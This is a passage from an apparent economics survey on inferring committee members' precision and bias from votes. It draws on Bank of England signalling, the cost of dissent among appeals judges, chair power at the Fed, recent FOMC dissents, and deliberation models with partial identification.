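Hansen and McMahon used 1,246 votes from the 142 meetings behind the baseline estimates. They counted a member as a veteran after 18 meetings, half the usual term. They compared each member's votes over time and with those of colleagues at the same meeting, and found that veterans were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher rate. Most of the change came after the first year, and voting did not shift further near the end of a term.

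This drop alone doesn't establish signalling, because better information could also cause it. Hansen and McMahon show that a hawk whose required odds stay at 0.4 while their precision rises from 1.4 to 3.3 would vote for high rates about nine percentage points less often on average. They therefore estimated the prior, the required odds and the precision together by maximum likelihood, letting the odds and the precision change with tenure. The table converts their average required odds to the bias π used here.

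| Members | Required odds, newcomer | Required odds, veteran | Bias, newcomer | Bias, veteran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Inflation-averse | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Inflation-tolerant | 1.52 | 11.22 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Internal | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| External | 1.42 | 7.18 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Average precision is almost the same for newcomers (2.5) and veterans (2.4). The estimates fit the simpler comparison well. With an even prior, they imply that a typical newcomer votes for the higher rate 51% of the time and a typical veteran 41%.

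The evidence for the first prediction is fairly strong. The result held when Hansen and McMahon dropped the committee's first 18 meetings, in which everyone was new, and when they excluded Mervyn King, the only member present throughout. The second prediction is harder to test. Hansen and McMahon sorted members into averse and tolerant by how often they voted for the higher rate. The classification in the table uses only their votes as veterans, so a member who happened to cast many low votes late in her term would count as tolerant and, for the same reason, would show a large rise in required odds. Their alternative classifications also rely on the voting record.

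The division into internal and external members does not depend on votes, but it provides little independent support because the baseline equation has a single tenure effect on the log odds. This effect multiplies everyone's odds by roughly the same factor (4.6 for internal members and 5.1 for external ones). External members start with higher odds, so the equation almost guarantees them a larger absolute rise.

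Reluctance to disagree among newcomers could explain why veterans are 16 percentage points more likely to dissent, but it does not fit the behaviour of inflation-averse newcomers. Newcomers who wanted to blend in should move towards their colleagues, yet these members start further from neutral than they end up. Hansen and McMahon also argue against learning about the economy as an explanation, because members who see the same data should come to agree, whereas the estimated odds diverge.

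Under this interpretation, the baseline biases of 0.35 for internal members and 0.66 for external ones mix preferences with reputation-building, and the veterans' figures are closer to members' real standards of proof. However, votes can identify only the gap between a member's bias and prior, so a newcomer who started with a higher estimate of inflationary pressure than the market's would look the same in the data as one who was signalling.

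### The effect on interest rates and mistakes

To measure the effect of signalling on policy, Hansen and McMahon simulated 10,000 five-year periods for a committee of five internal and four external members. They compared it with an otherwise identical committee whose newcomers used the veterans' required odds. After one year, the signalling committee's interest rate was at least a quarter point higher with probability 0.41. After five years, that probability was 0.93, and the probability of a gap of at least half a point was 0.74.

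Signalling also reduced the average number of mistakes in 60 meetings from 6.3 to 4.0. It makes internal newcomers, who are already hawkish, more hawkish, but it moves external newcomers closer to neutral. The second effect matters more because external members are less precise, so their votes depend more on their required odds. Hansen and McMahon conclude that regular turnover and published votes are useful because both strengthen the incentive to signal.

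The simulation adds up quarter-point differences over five years without letting the economy respond. In reality, a committee that had kept rates half a point higher would face different inflation and options at its next meeting. The fall in mistakes also depends on the estimated bias of 0.88 for veteran external members. If the true figure were closer to neutral, signalling would have less bias to correct.

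### How a small cost of dissent inflates precision

Suppose three judges, each neutral and with a precision of 2, decide cases with an even prior. Each forms the right opinion 84% of the time. They first tell one another how they intend to vote. A judge who finds herself alone either dissents or votes with the other two, only to avoid dissenting and without changing her mind.

With π = 0.5, a judge loses 0.5 from a wrong vote. If she puts the probability of state 1 at p, voting against her own opinion raises her expected loss by |p − 0.5|. She therefore votes with a majority she disagrees with if |p − 0.5| is less than the dissent cost c. If c is 0.1, only judges whose p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 would do so.

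A researcher who ignores the cost and fits the mixture model will get these results:

| Cost of dissent | Unanimous cases | Apparent accuracy of a judge | Apparent precision | Apparent error rate of the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 84% | 2.00 | 6.8% |
| 0.10 | 70% | 89% | 2.41 | 3.6% |
| 0.25 | 82% | 94% | 3.04 | 1.2% |

The true error rate is 6.8% in every row, because a lone judge who gives way to the majority never changes the outcome. A cost of dissent one fifth as large as the cost of a wrong vote raises the estimated precision by about 20% and nearly halves the apparent error rate. At a cost of 0.5, nobody would dissent, and the method would estimate infinite precision.

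In this example the mixture model also fits the distorted votes perfectly, so the researcher would have no warning. The distortion does not affect estimated bias here because the judges are alike. When judges differ, those in the minority who give way make everyone's standards of proof look more similar than they are.

### Estimating the cost from panels of judges

Appeals courts offer a way to measure the cost of dissent, because the same judge sits with different colleagues. *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus* (Fischman 2007) studies asylum cases, in which Judge Stephen Reinhardt voted for the asylum seeker 62% of the time and Judge Clifford Wallace 4%. The court assigned judges to cases at random, so the two faced similar cases. If they had voted this way regardless of their colleagues, a panel with both of them would have split in at least 58% of cases, even if they ranked the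 claims identically, but 95% of the decisions in the study were unanimous.

Fischman's model is ideological, with no right answer and no private signals. Each judge has a position on a line and each case has a threshold, and a judge whose position is above the threshold prefers the asylum seeker. The distance between her position and the threshold measures how strongly she feels. If the panel splits, the dissenter bears one cost and each judge in the majority bears another, for example from having to answer the dissent. The judges vote in random order.

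A judge in the minority gives way if she is close to the threshold and at least one of her colleagues feels strongly. If she feels strongly and neither colleague does, they give way to her, and the panel rules unanimously for a view that only she held at first. A dissent occurs when neither side gives way.

Fischman estimated the model on 1,892 asylum cases that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided from 1992 to 2000. The cost of a dissent was 1.71 to the dissenter and 1.36 to each majority judge, on a scale where the median Democratic and Republican appointees are 0.85 apart. A test strongly rejected the hypothesis that both costs are zero. In 977 sex discrimination cases from other circuits, where the parties' medians are 2.98 apart, the dissenter's cost was 3.21 and the majority's cost was not clearly different from zero.

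According to the estimates, panels were initially unanimous in only 49% of the asylum cases and 57% of the discrimination cases. They resolved more than 80% of their disagreements before the decision, and in about a third of those compromises the majority gave way to the minority. Deciding alone, Reinhardt would have favoured the asylum seeker 92% of the time and Wallace 1%, so their voting records understate how much they disagreed.

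The published version, *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges* (Fischman, 2011), reports that the consensus model fits the asylum votes substantially better than a comparable model of sincere voting. Other evidence also suggests that dissent is costly. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) found fewer dissents in appeals courts with heavier caseloads, where writing a dissent takes time from other work, and more dissents in courts with ideologically diverse judges.

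A judge may change her vote because her colleagues persuaded her or because she wants to avoid conflict with them. The voting record is the same in both cases, and Fischman's model attributes both to the cost of dissent. If some judges were persuaded, the true cost is smaller than his estimate.

### Does the chair decide?

In many central banks the chair proposes the interest rate and almost never loses the vote. *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance* (Claussen, Matsen and colleagues, 2011) shows that the chair's right to set the agenda, combined with members' overconfidence, can explain why chairs rarely lose even though members often disagree. A chair might also win every vote by proposing only rates that will pass.

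*Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) compares four procedures using the decisions of five central banks. Under simple majority, the committee adopts the rate its median member prefers. Under the dictator procedure, one member sets the rate she prefers. If only the chair can propose a rate, the committee adopts the one closest to her preference that the median member likes at least as much as the current rate. Under consensus, changing the rate takes more than a bare majority.

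| Rate before the meeting | Simple majority | Dictator | Chair alone proposes | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | 3.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% | 3.00% |
| 2.75% | 3.00% | 4.00% | 3.25% | 3.00% |
| 3.50% | 3.00% | 4.00% | 3.50% | 3.50% |
| 5.00% | 3.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% |

The consensus procedure fitted the decisions best. Under this procedure, the interest rate stays the same whenever it lies between the rates that the key members prefer, which can explain why committees often leave it unchanged.

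That study assumed the need for extra votes. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, obtained the same outcomes from a model in which the chair proposes first and, if the proposal is rejected, the median member has some chance to make a counter-proposal. They estimated the model on 274 meetings between 1974 and 2008 of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, using the inflation and unemployment figures that members had at the time.

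The model in which the chair shares power with the median member fitted better than the dictator model, both overall and under each of the five chairs. The committee left the rate unchanged at about 53% of meetings, but the dictator model predicted no change at fewer than 7%. It also predicted that nearly 60% of decisions would reverse the previous one, compared with 3% in the data. A 2022 study of the Bank of Canada, *How do central banks make decisions?*, also favoured shared power over a model in which the median member decides.

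The comparison may be unfair to the dictator model, in which the chair resets the rate whenever it is more than a quarter point from her preference. A chair with full control who disliked frequent changes would also leave rates unchanged and seldom reverse direction. Even within the preferred model, the data cannot show whether the chair is more hawkish or more dovish than the median member. The consensus column would be the same if the chair wanted 3% and the median member 4%.

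Riboni and Ruge-Murcia used only the committee's decisions, so their estimates don't measure any individual member's precision or bias. But their results affect how to interpret a vote for the chair's proposal. A member may prefer another rate but support the proposal because they expect no better outcome if it fails.

### The Federal Open Market Committee

All these problems arise at the FOMC. Its twelve voters are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and five of the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. The other presidents join the discussion but don't vote. Laurence Meyer, a former governor whom Riboni and Ruge-Murcia cite, recalled that each meeting had only two "dissent seats", which went to whoever claimed them first.

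EconReporter's *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* (2026) describes a run of unanimous votes under Chair Jerome Powell from July 2022 to September 2024, about 17 scheduled meetings. If each of twelve members independently voted for the right rate 90% of the time, all twelve would be right at a single meeting with probability 0.28, and 17 such meetings in a row would be practically impossible. For an even chance of such a run, each member would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. A neutral member with an even prior would need a precision of about 5.4 to be right that often, twice the estimate for the Bank of England's internal members. Yet according to EconReporter, officials disagreed more at some of those meetings than at a meeting in April 2026 that had four dissents.

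Dissent has since returned. The table lists five of the split votes of 2025 and 2026.

| Meeting | Votes against | What the dissenters wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2 | Stephen Miran a larger cut, Jeff Schmid no cut |
| December 2025 | 3 | Miran a larger cut, Schmid and Austan Goolsbee no cut |
| April 2026 | 4 | Miran a cut; Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan no hint of future cuts |
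| July 2026 | 3 | Hammack, Kashkari and Logan a quarter-point rise |
| October 2026 | 2 | Lisa Cook and Hammack a quarter-point rise |

Gioino's *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026) reports the October votes, in which Cook and Hammack were the first governor and regional president in 34 years to dissent on the same side. De Chazal's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026* gives the December positions, and Newsquawk's *Today’s Fedspeak includes hawkish dissenters Hammack, Kashkari, Logan* gives the July ones. According to Kitco's *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026), Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in 2026, faced his first dissents at his second meeting, whereas Powell faced his at his eleventh.

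These split votes are more informative than unanimous ones but fit the two-option model badly. In October and December 2025 some dissenters wanted a lower rate than the majority and others wanted a higher one. In April 2026 three of the four dissenters objected to the wording of the statement, so it would be a mistake to code their votes as votes for a higher rate.

Dissent follows custom as well as economics. A chart in MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026) divides the record into a period of frequent dissent from 1965 to 1995 and one of consensus from 1995 to 2025. The St. Louis Fed found only a weak link between dissents and economic conditions from 1957 to 2013. Applying the two-step method to each period separately would probably make members appear to have become much better informed around 1995, even if only their willingness to dissent had changed.

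Officials' interest-rate projections reveal some of the hidden disagreement. The Federal Reserve publishes them four times a year, and they include those of Reserve Bank presidents who have no vote. In December 2025 only two voters dissented in favour of no cut, but Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* (2025) counted six officials whose projections implied that they opposed one. Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) reported that the resistance extended well beyond the voters to presidents without a vote that year. Unlike a yes-or-no vote, the projections show how far apart officials are, but researchers cannot match them with individual voting records when they are published because they are anonymous.

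FOMC transcripts show who said what, and the two structural studies of the committee described earlier use the recommendations recorded in them. The 2026 study, by Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, treats reputation differently from Hansen and McMahon. In career-concerns models, members value their reputation for its own sake, whereas in Hansen and McMahon's model, new members of the Bank of England's committee want to look tough on inflation only because expected inflation affects the economy.

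Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue that recommendations are strategic too, because the preferences members state in the transcripts, especially the chair's, already allow for what the others will accept. They cite a 2008 study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, which found that members became less inclined to dissent from the chair after learning in 1993 that the Fed would publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Because of this delay, the transcripts of the 2025 and 2026 meetings will not be available until the early 2030s.

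## Deliberation before the vote and partial identification

The estimates for the Supreme Court and the Bank of England assume that members form their opinions separately and then vote, but both bodies discuss a question before deciding it, as do panels of appeals judges. Discussion undermines the two-step method because it makes votes depend on one another even given the state, and because the same committee can use a discussion in many different ways.

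Suppose three neutral judges with an even prior each receive a signal that is right 80% of the time. If they don't talk, each votes according to her own signal, and the panel is unanimous in 52% of cases. If they first share their signals, all three vote with the majority of the signals, and the panel is always unanimous. Either way, the panel reaches the wrong decision in 10.4% of cases. The two-step method would recover the 80% from the silent panel's votes, but it would estimate infinite precision and an error rate of zero from the votes of the panel that talked.

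The researcher can't correct for this by assuming that judges always share their signals. A judge who expects her colleagues to ignore what she says has no reason to tell the truth, which gives them reason to ignore her. Voting as if nobody had spoken is therefore always an equilibrium too, and there are many others in which judges share some of what they know. Depending on the equilibrium, these three judges could be unanimous in anywhere from 52% to 100% of cases, so the votes no longer identify a single precision and bias.

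### A mediator in place of the conversation

In *Can Words Get in the Way?* (2018), Iaryczower and colleagues estimated a model with discussion for criminal cases in the US courts of appeals, where they found that a judge's vote depends on who her colleagues are. The state is 1 if the trial court made a legal error and 0 if it did not. A vote of 1 is a vote to overturn the trial court's decision, and two votes out of three decide the case. Bias, π, and the common prior, ρ, have their usual meanings. Each judge's private signal is either "error" or "no error", and it is right with probability q, which is above one half. This accuracy replaces precision.

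Outsiders don't know what the judges say to one another, so the model replaces the conversation with a fictional mediator. Each judge privately reports her signal to the mediator. The mediator randomly chooses a pattern of three votes, with probabilities that depend on the reports, and privately recommends a vote to each judge, who is free to ignore it. There are eight possible sets of reports and eight possible vote patterns, so 64 probabilities describe the mediator.

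No real court has a mediator, but a result in game theory justifies assuming one. The outcomes that a mediator can produce in equilibrium are the same as those that judges could produce by talking, whatever the order or form, so the researcher can study every possible discussion at once.

A communication equilibrium is a set of mediator probabilities that gives every judge reason to report her signal honestly and to follow the recommendation. The obedience conditions concern the vote. For a judge with a given signal, they are

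Pr(ω = 1 | recommendation 1, signal, pivotal) ≥ π,

Pr(ω = 1 | recommendation 0, signal, pivotal) ≤ π.

As in strategic voting without discussion, the judge assumes that her vote is pivotal, which here means that her two colleagues disagree. There are twelve conditions, one for each combination of the three judges, two signals and two recommendations.

The honesty conditions require that a judge expect no gain from misreporting her signal, even if she plans to disregard the mediator's advice. After a false report, she could obey the mediator, do the opposite, always overturn or always uphold. Ruling out a gain from each of these four plans, for every judge and signal, takes another 24 conditions.

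These conditions still admit some odd equilibria. If all three judges always vote to uphold, no judge can change the result alone, so none has a reason to vote differently, even if she is sure the trial court erred. Iaryczower and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which every judge has a bias of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.6, and the prior is 0.1. Even three "error" signals would raise the probability of an error only to 0.27, so no judge should ever want to overturn. Yet in one equilibrium judges sometimes vote to overturn, because each judge advised to do so is certain that her vote will not be decisive.

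To exclude such cases, Iaryczower and colleagues assume that each judge has a 1% chance of accidentally casting the opposite of the vote she intended. Every vote then has some chance of being pivotal, so no judge can be certain that her vote doesn't matter and vote against her own opinion for that reason.

### How discussion can mislead accurate judges

Communication can still produce very bad decisions. Iaryczower and colleagues describe a three-judge panel with an even prior, in which each judge's signal is right 90% of the time. Judge 1 has a bias of 0.25, so she overturns readily, and the other two have a bias of 0.6. In one communication equilibrium, the panel overturns only 26% of the time after the signals "error", "no error", "error", although the probability that the trial court erred is 90% given those signals.

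Suppose Judge 1's signal is "error" and the mediator advises her to uphold. Her vote matters only if her colleagues split, so she asks which signals they are likely to have when the mediator advises her to uphold and them to split.

| Signals of judges 2 and 3 | Probability, with judge 1 seeing "error" | Chance that the mediator advises judge 1 to uphold and splits the others | Probability that the trial court erred |
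|---|---|---|---|
| Both "no error" | 0.045 | 0.345 | 0.10 |
| "No error", "error" | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.90 |
| "Error", "no error" | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.90 |
| Both "error" | 0.365 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

Multiplying the second and third columns gives 0.0155 for the first row and a total of 0.0014 for the others. Judge 1 concludes that, if her vote matters, there is a 91.5% chance that both colleagues saw "no error". Her probability that the trial court erred falls from 0.90 to 0.17. (The paper calls 0.17 the probability of no error, but the calculation shows it is the probability of error.) Since 0.17 is below her bias of 0.25, she upholds.

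Each judge's reasoning is correct, but the panel as a whole ignores its evidence. After three "error" signals, there is a 74% chance that the mediator advises all three judges to uphold. Each judge disregards this possibility because her vote could not change a unanimous decision. She considers only the rare split votes, in which the advice to uphold is well founded. The panel overturns about 26% of the time whatever the signals are, so with an even prior it is wrong in half of all cases. If the judges never spoke, there would be an equilibrium in which each voted according to her own signal, and the panel would be wrong in only 2.8% of cases.

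The printed example depends on accidental votes being very rare. If 1% of votes were accidental, unanimous advice to uphold would occasionally produce a split, and judge 1 would have to allow for the chance that all three signals had indicated an error. The probability she assigned to an error would rise to 0.39, and she would overturn. For her to follow the advice, fewer than about 0.3% of votes would have to be accidental. Iaryczower and colleagues repeated their estimates with rates of 0.1% and 0.0001%, and the results were qualitatively the same.

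### The sharp identified set

If μ(v|t) is the mediator's probability of recommending vote pattern v after signals t, the frequency of each pattern in the data should be

p(v) = Σ μ(v|t) Pr(t),

where the sum runs over the eight possible sets of signals, and Pr(t) depends on the prior and the judges' accuracy. The identified set contains every combination of ρ, q and π for which some communication equilibrium satisfies this equation for all eight patterns. Economists call the set sharp when it leaves out every value that the model and the data together rule out.

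The votes of a three-member committee are unlikely to identify unique parameter values. The eight possible vote patterns give only seven free frequencies, while the model has seven parameters (the prior, three accuracies and three biases) and another 56 free probabilities for the mediator. Without the honesty and obedience conditions, the identified set would contain almost all parameter values.

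The researcher no longer needs to assume, as Iaryczower and Shum did for the Supreme Court, that the judges play the same equilibrium in every comparable case. The equilibrium conditions are linear in the mediator's probabilities, so the average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. If judges behaved one way in some cases and another way in the rest, a single set of mediator probabilities would reproduce the overall frequencies.

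Estimation again takes two steps. In the first, Iaryczower and colleagues estimate the probabilities of the eight vote patterns from facts about the case and the judges, using a multinomial logit (a logit for more than two outcomes). They allow votes to be dependent given the state, but require that swapping the labels of two judges, along with their traits and votes, leaves the probabilities unchanged.

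In the second step, a computer searches at each point on a fine grid of parameter values for the mediator probabilities that minimise a weighted sum of squared differences between the predicted and estimated frequencies, subject to the honesty and obedience conditions. This is a quadratic programming problem, meaning that it minimises a quadratic function under linear conditions, and standard software solves it quickly. The grid points where this sum is smallest form the estimated identified set.

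To allow for sampling error, the researchers also compute a 95% confidence set. It consists of the points whose squared distance, weighted by the precision of the estimated frequencies and multiplied by the number of cases, is below about 14.1, the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with seven degrees of freedom. They report that the confidence set is not much larger than the estimated set.

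### Which judges could have cast these votes

Less accurate judges must have biases close to the prior. The strongest evidence a discussion can reveal is three signals pointing the same way, which multiply or divide the odds of an error by (q/(1 − q))³. A judge who sometimes overturns and sometimes upholds must have a bias between the two resulting probabilities of error. The table gives these outer limits for two priors, and the identified set lies inside them.

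| Accuracy q | Possible bias, prior 0.5 | Possible bias, prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.07 to 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.76 |
| 0.90 | almost any | almost any |

Signals that are right half the time carry no information. The range of possible biases then shrinks to the prior, because a judge with any other bias would always vote the same way. Judges with accurate signals can learn enough from a discussion to overcome a strong inclination, so their biases can lie far from the prior and from one another.

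The last column also shows that a low prior and a bias towards overturning offset each other. If just 20% of appeals have merit and accuracy is 0.6, three "error" signals raise the probability of an error to only 0.46. A neutral judge would never overturn, so judges who do overturn must have a bias below 0.46. Discussion therefore does not help distinguish the prior from the bias.

### The appeals court cases

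The 3,239 cases involve 523 judges and come from a database of appeals court decisions between 1925 and 1996. Panels unanimously upheld the trial court in 72.2% of cases and unanimously overturned it in 21.0%. They divided in the other 6.8%, upholding the trial court in 4.0% of all cases and overturning it in 2.8%.

Because the vote probabilities depend on the case, Iaryczower and colleagues report most results for a benchmark case, a federal white-collar prosecution in which the main issue on appeal is whether the trial court should have admitted some evidence. The panel has two male Republicans and one male Democrat. The estimated probabilities are 0.676 for a unanimous vote to uphold, 0.224 for a unanimous vote to overturn, and between 0.010 and 0.025 for each of the six divided patterns. Overall, the panel overturns 26.6% of the time.

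Very different panels could have produced these frequencies. The table compares three.

| How the panel decides | Prior ρ | Judges' accuracy | Panel's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion (two-step method) | 0.27 | about 96% | 0.4% |
| Judges share their signals and follow the majority | 0.25 | 90% | 2.8% |
| The misleading equilibrium described above | 0.50 | 90% | 50% |

The first row comes from applying the three-voter formulas to the benchmark probabilities, and it reproduces them exactly. The second row reproduces them almost exactly if the judges sometimes show their disagreement in the vote and otherwise vote unanimously. Iaryczower and colleagues constructed the third row to match the benchmark. So even a researcher who knew the vote probabilities perfectly could not tell whether the panel was nearly always right or no more accurate than a coin toss.

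The reported estimates are for panels of three equally accurate judges, at priors of 0.5 and 0.2. At a prior of 0.5, judges with low accuracy must be close to neutral, while more accurate judges may be strongly inclined to uphold. Because panels uphold so often, no level of accuracy is consistent with a strong inclination to overturn.

Iaryczower and colleagues measure how much three judges differ in bias with an index, H, which adds up the squared differences between each pair of judges. H is zero when all three have the same bias and can't exceed two. When the judges' information has low accuracy, only values of H near zero fit the data. When accuracy is high, H can reach 1.06, about the value for judges with biases of 0.92, 0.50 and 0.08. They conclude that frequent unanimity does not show that judges want the same thing, since discussion between well-informed judges with very different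 standards of proof can also produce it.

Unanimous cases, which ideal-point models discard, affect these estimates. When Iaryczower and colleagues removed the unanimous votes and kept only the relative frequencies of the divided ones, the estimated range of error rates was much lower.

### Whether discussion reduces mistakes

For each point in the identified set, Iaryczower and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest error rates among the communication equilibria that reproduce the observed votes. They then solved the model for the same judges without discussion, keeping only "responsive" equilibria, in which the panel's decision depends on the judges' signals. Finally, they compared the two ranges of error rates.

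When judges have similar biases or are very accurate, every responsive equilibrium without discussion has a lower error rate than every equilibrium with discussion that fits the data. Discussion does better when judges' biases differ widely or their signals are imprecise, most clearly at a prior of 0.2. Judges with very different standards of proof make more mistakes without discussion, and judges with weak signals benefit from pooling them.

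Differences in bias also limit how bad the outcome of deliberation can be. A judge strongly inclined to overturn will vote to uphold only if what she learns from her colleagues is convincing. Panels with widely differing biases can therefore match the observed votes only if their judges are accurate and use their information well. Like-minded judges are easier to sway, so they have many possible equilibria, including bad ones.

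The comparison leaves out some of the benefits of discussion. For about 14% of the points in the set at a prior of 0.5, and 8% at a prior of 0.2, the judges' signals are too weak and their biases too different for a responsive equilibrium to exist without discussion. At those points, a panel that couldn't talk would always reach the same decision, whatever the judges' signals.

### How much the identified set can support

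These results show what discussion does if the judges are like-minded, or if their signals are weak, but the votes don't show which description is true of the judges. The share of grid points that favour discussion can't be treated as a probability, because all the points are equally consistent with the data and their number depends on how the researcher draws the grid.

The finding that discussion does harm also depends heavily on the assumed prior. A panel's error rate can't be lower than the gap between how often it overturns and how often it should. If half of all appeals have merit and the panel overturns 26.6% of the time, it must be wrong in at least 23.4% of cases. The hypothetical panel without discussion doesn't have to match the observed votes, so it can overturn half the time. If its judges have an accuracy of 0.7 and vote according to their signals, it errs in 21.6% of cases.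 At a prior of 0.5, discussion therefore looks harmful for such judges mainly because the assumed prior is so far from the observed rate of overturning.

At a prior of 0.2 the gap is 6.6 points, and a panel voting by signals does better than that once accuracy is above about 0.84. Iaryczower and colleagues say the error rate of the best equilibrium falls to zero in this case, which can't be exactly right for the benchmark probabilities.

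With a prior of 0.25, the harm from discussion can disappear. In the second row of the table above, judges with an accuracy of 0.9 share their signals and follow the majority, and they are wrong 2.8% of the time. They would be wrong equally often if they voted by their own signals without talking, provided their biases lie between about 0.04 and 0.75. Other equilibria at this prior are worse, so discussion could still do harm, but the votes are also consistent with no harm. Whatever the prior, though, talking can add little if judges are accurate and have similar standards of proof, because voting by their own signals already uses nearly all the information they have.

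The calculation that assumes judges always choose the best available equilibrium supports the same conclusion. Discussion reduces the sum of the judges' expected losses only slightly, except where both accuracy and disagreement are high. When only equilibria that fit the votes at a prior of 0.5 are allowed, like-minded judges with an accuracy of 0.9 who talk do worse than judges with an accuracy of 0.8 who don't. The assumed prior again explains much of this loss.

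Iaryczower and colleagues used differences in workload to shrink the set. Judges in circuits with more cases per judge have less time to talk, but should have the same biases as other judges, so the set keeps only parameter values that fit the votes at every level of workload. Combining seven levels reduced the set from 38,963 grid points to 13,912. The lowest possible bias rose from 0.20 for all three judges to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.50, which would exclude the panel in the misleading example. The highest possible value of H fell from 1.06 to 0.67. Their conclusions about discussion did not change, because the smaller set still contained many like-minded panels.

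This refinement requires workload to affect votes only through discussion. That is doubtful, because judges in busier courts also have less time to write dissents, which could make their panels more unanimous even if they talked just as much. The model leaves out any reluctance to dissent, so shared information or shared preferences must explain all the unanimity. Fischman's estimates for asylum cases suggest that this reluctance could account for a large part of it.

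The main conclusions also held across the whole confidence set, which accounts for sampling error, and when the sample was limited mainly to appeals about sentencing and the sufficiency of the evidence. It is less clear that a single right answer existed in disputes over whether evidence was admissible, because the law on searches changed during the period.

### What happens when people take a straw vote

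Laboratory experiments can show which equilibria people tend to choose, because the experimenter knows every participant's signal. Iaryczower and colleagues cite two such experiments. In a 2000 study by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, participants took a straw vote before the real one. More than 90% revealed their signals truthfully. Their own signals still had a significant effect on their final votes, although in theory they should have relied on the pooled evidence. In a 2011 study, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let groups talk freely, and participants usually disclosed their information truthfully and used it well.

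Participants who can simply say what they know seem to do so. This makes the misleading equilibria less plausible, since those equilibria depend on judges seeing only recommendations that conceal their colleagues' signals. But unlike the participants, real judges know one another's leanings, sit together again, and argue about legal questions that are much less clear than an experimental signal. The experiments therefore do not establish that appeals panels reach the good equilibria.

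### When researchers can observe the discussion

Later studies narrow the range of explanations by using committees whose discussions are recorded. López-Moctezuma studies the Federal Open Market Committee, where members give their recommendations one after another. The transcripts show the order, so he needs no mediator and can calculate what each member should have learned from earlier speakers. Each earlier recommendation changes a member's cutoff by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, divided by θ². Suppose an earlier speaker recommends the high rate with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 0. That recommendation multiplies the odds of state 1 by 4.5 and lowers the cutoff of a neutral member with precision θ = 2 from 0.50 to 0.12.

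He estimates that listening to earlier speakers would change a typical member's recommendation in 36% of meetings. The order of speakers matters little, because even the best alternative, in which experienced members speak first, would reduce the probability of a mistake by only 3%. He treats the recommendations as sincere, although Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue that they are partly strategic.

The Supreme Court has a similar sequence. After hearing a case, the justices vote privately in conference, traditionally in order of seniority. Lopez-Moctezuma, in *Sequential Voting in the U.S. Supreme Court*, presents evidence that junior justices systematically take their senior colleagues' votes into account. If so, the justices' final votes are probably not independent given the state, and the two-step estimates for the Court overstate how well informed the justices are.

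The most detailed record of discussion comes from the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs and medical devices. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) study 803 questions that these committees voted on between 2007 and 2020, and treat the presenters' answers to members' questions as public signals. To measure the signals, they trained an algorithm on the reasons members gave for their votes, so that it learned which phrases go with approval and which with rejection. They then applied it to the transcripts of the presentations and answers, in blocks of 300 terms. They use these signals to trace how a committee's belief about a product changed during the meeting, and to estimate members' preferences from their final votes.

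Canen and Iaryczower found that discussion substantially increases accuracy, and that cutting the time for questions would usually be harmful. The expected probability of a correct recommendation is above 80% for seven of the fifteen committees and below 50% for four, almost entirely because of their members' preferences.

This finding is compatible with the appeals court results because the two models treat discussion differently. In the FDA model, committee members have no private signals, so they can't mislead one another. The questions bring in evidence from outside the committee, so a shorter meeting leaves members with less of it. In the appeals court model, the judges already hold all the information between them, and discussion only redistributes it. Like the studies of votes alone, the FDA study can't fully separate preferences from prior beliefs.

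Assuming that members have the same information is a more general way to avoid the problem of private talk. An and Tang (2013), in *Identifying Structural Models of Committee Decisions with Heterogeneous Tastes and Ideological Bias*, study committees whose members all see the same evidence but weigh it differently, and who may want their recommendations to agree with the final decision. They use changes in the shared evidence to identify how members differ. The approach suits committees that work from a common file, but it assumes away the differences in private information that the two-step method was designed to measure.

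Research up to 2026 has also used changes in secrecy rules. Iaryczower and colleagues study career concerns at the Federal Reserve using an unexpected change in what the public could learn about the committee's deliberations. The change altered what members stood to gain or lose by speaking, which allows a comparison that votes under one set of rules could not provide. The researchers found that the benefits of members' wish to appear competent and unbiased outweigh the harm from their conformity.

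Deb and Renou, by contrast, assume much less about how members learn. In *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, they note that under these weaker assumptions researchers can recover the ranking of members' cutoffs from votes, but none of the underlying parameters.

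## What vote records reveal without assumptions about signals

Justice Breyer's estimated bias of 0.47 in the economics cases depends on the assumption that the noise in his signal is normally distributed. Without that assumption, the first-step estimates still imply that the law favours the plaintiff in 0.610 × 0.934/(0.610 × 0.934 + 0.390 × 0.140), or 91%, of the cases in which he votes for the plaintiff, and in 11% of those in which he votes for the defendant. If he votes sincerely and judges probabilities correctly, he votes for the plaintiff only when his probability that the law favours the plaintiff is at least π, his bias. Those probabilities average 0.91, so π can be at most 0.91. By the same reasoning, his votes for the defendant imply that π is at least 0.11. Any bias between 0.11 and 0.91 therefore fits his votes.

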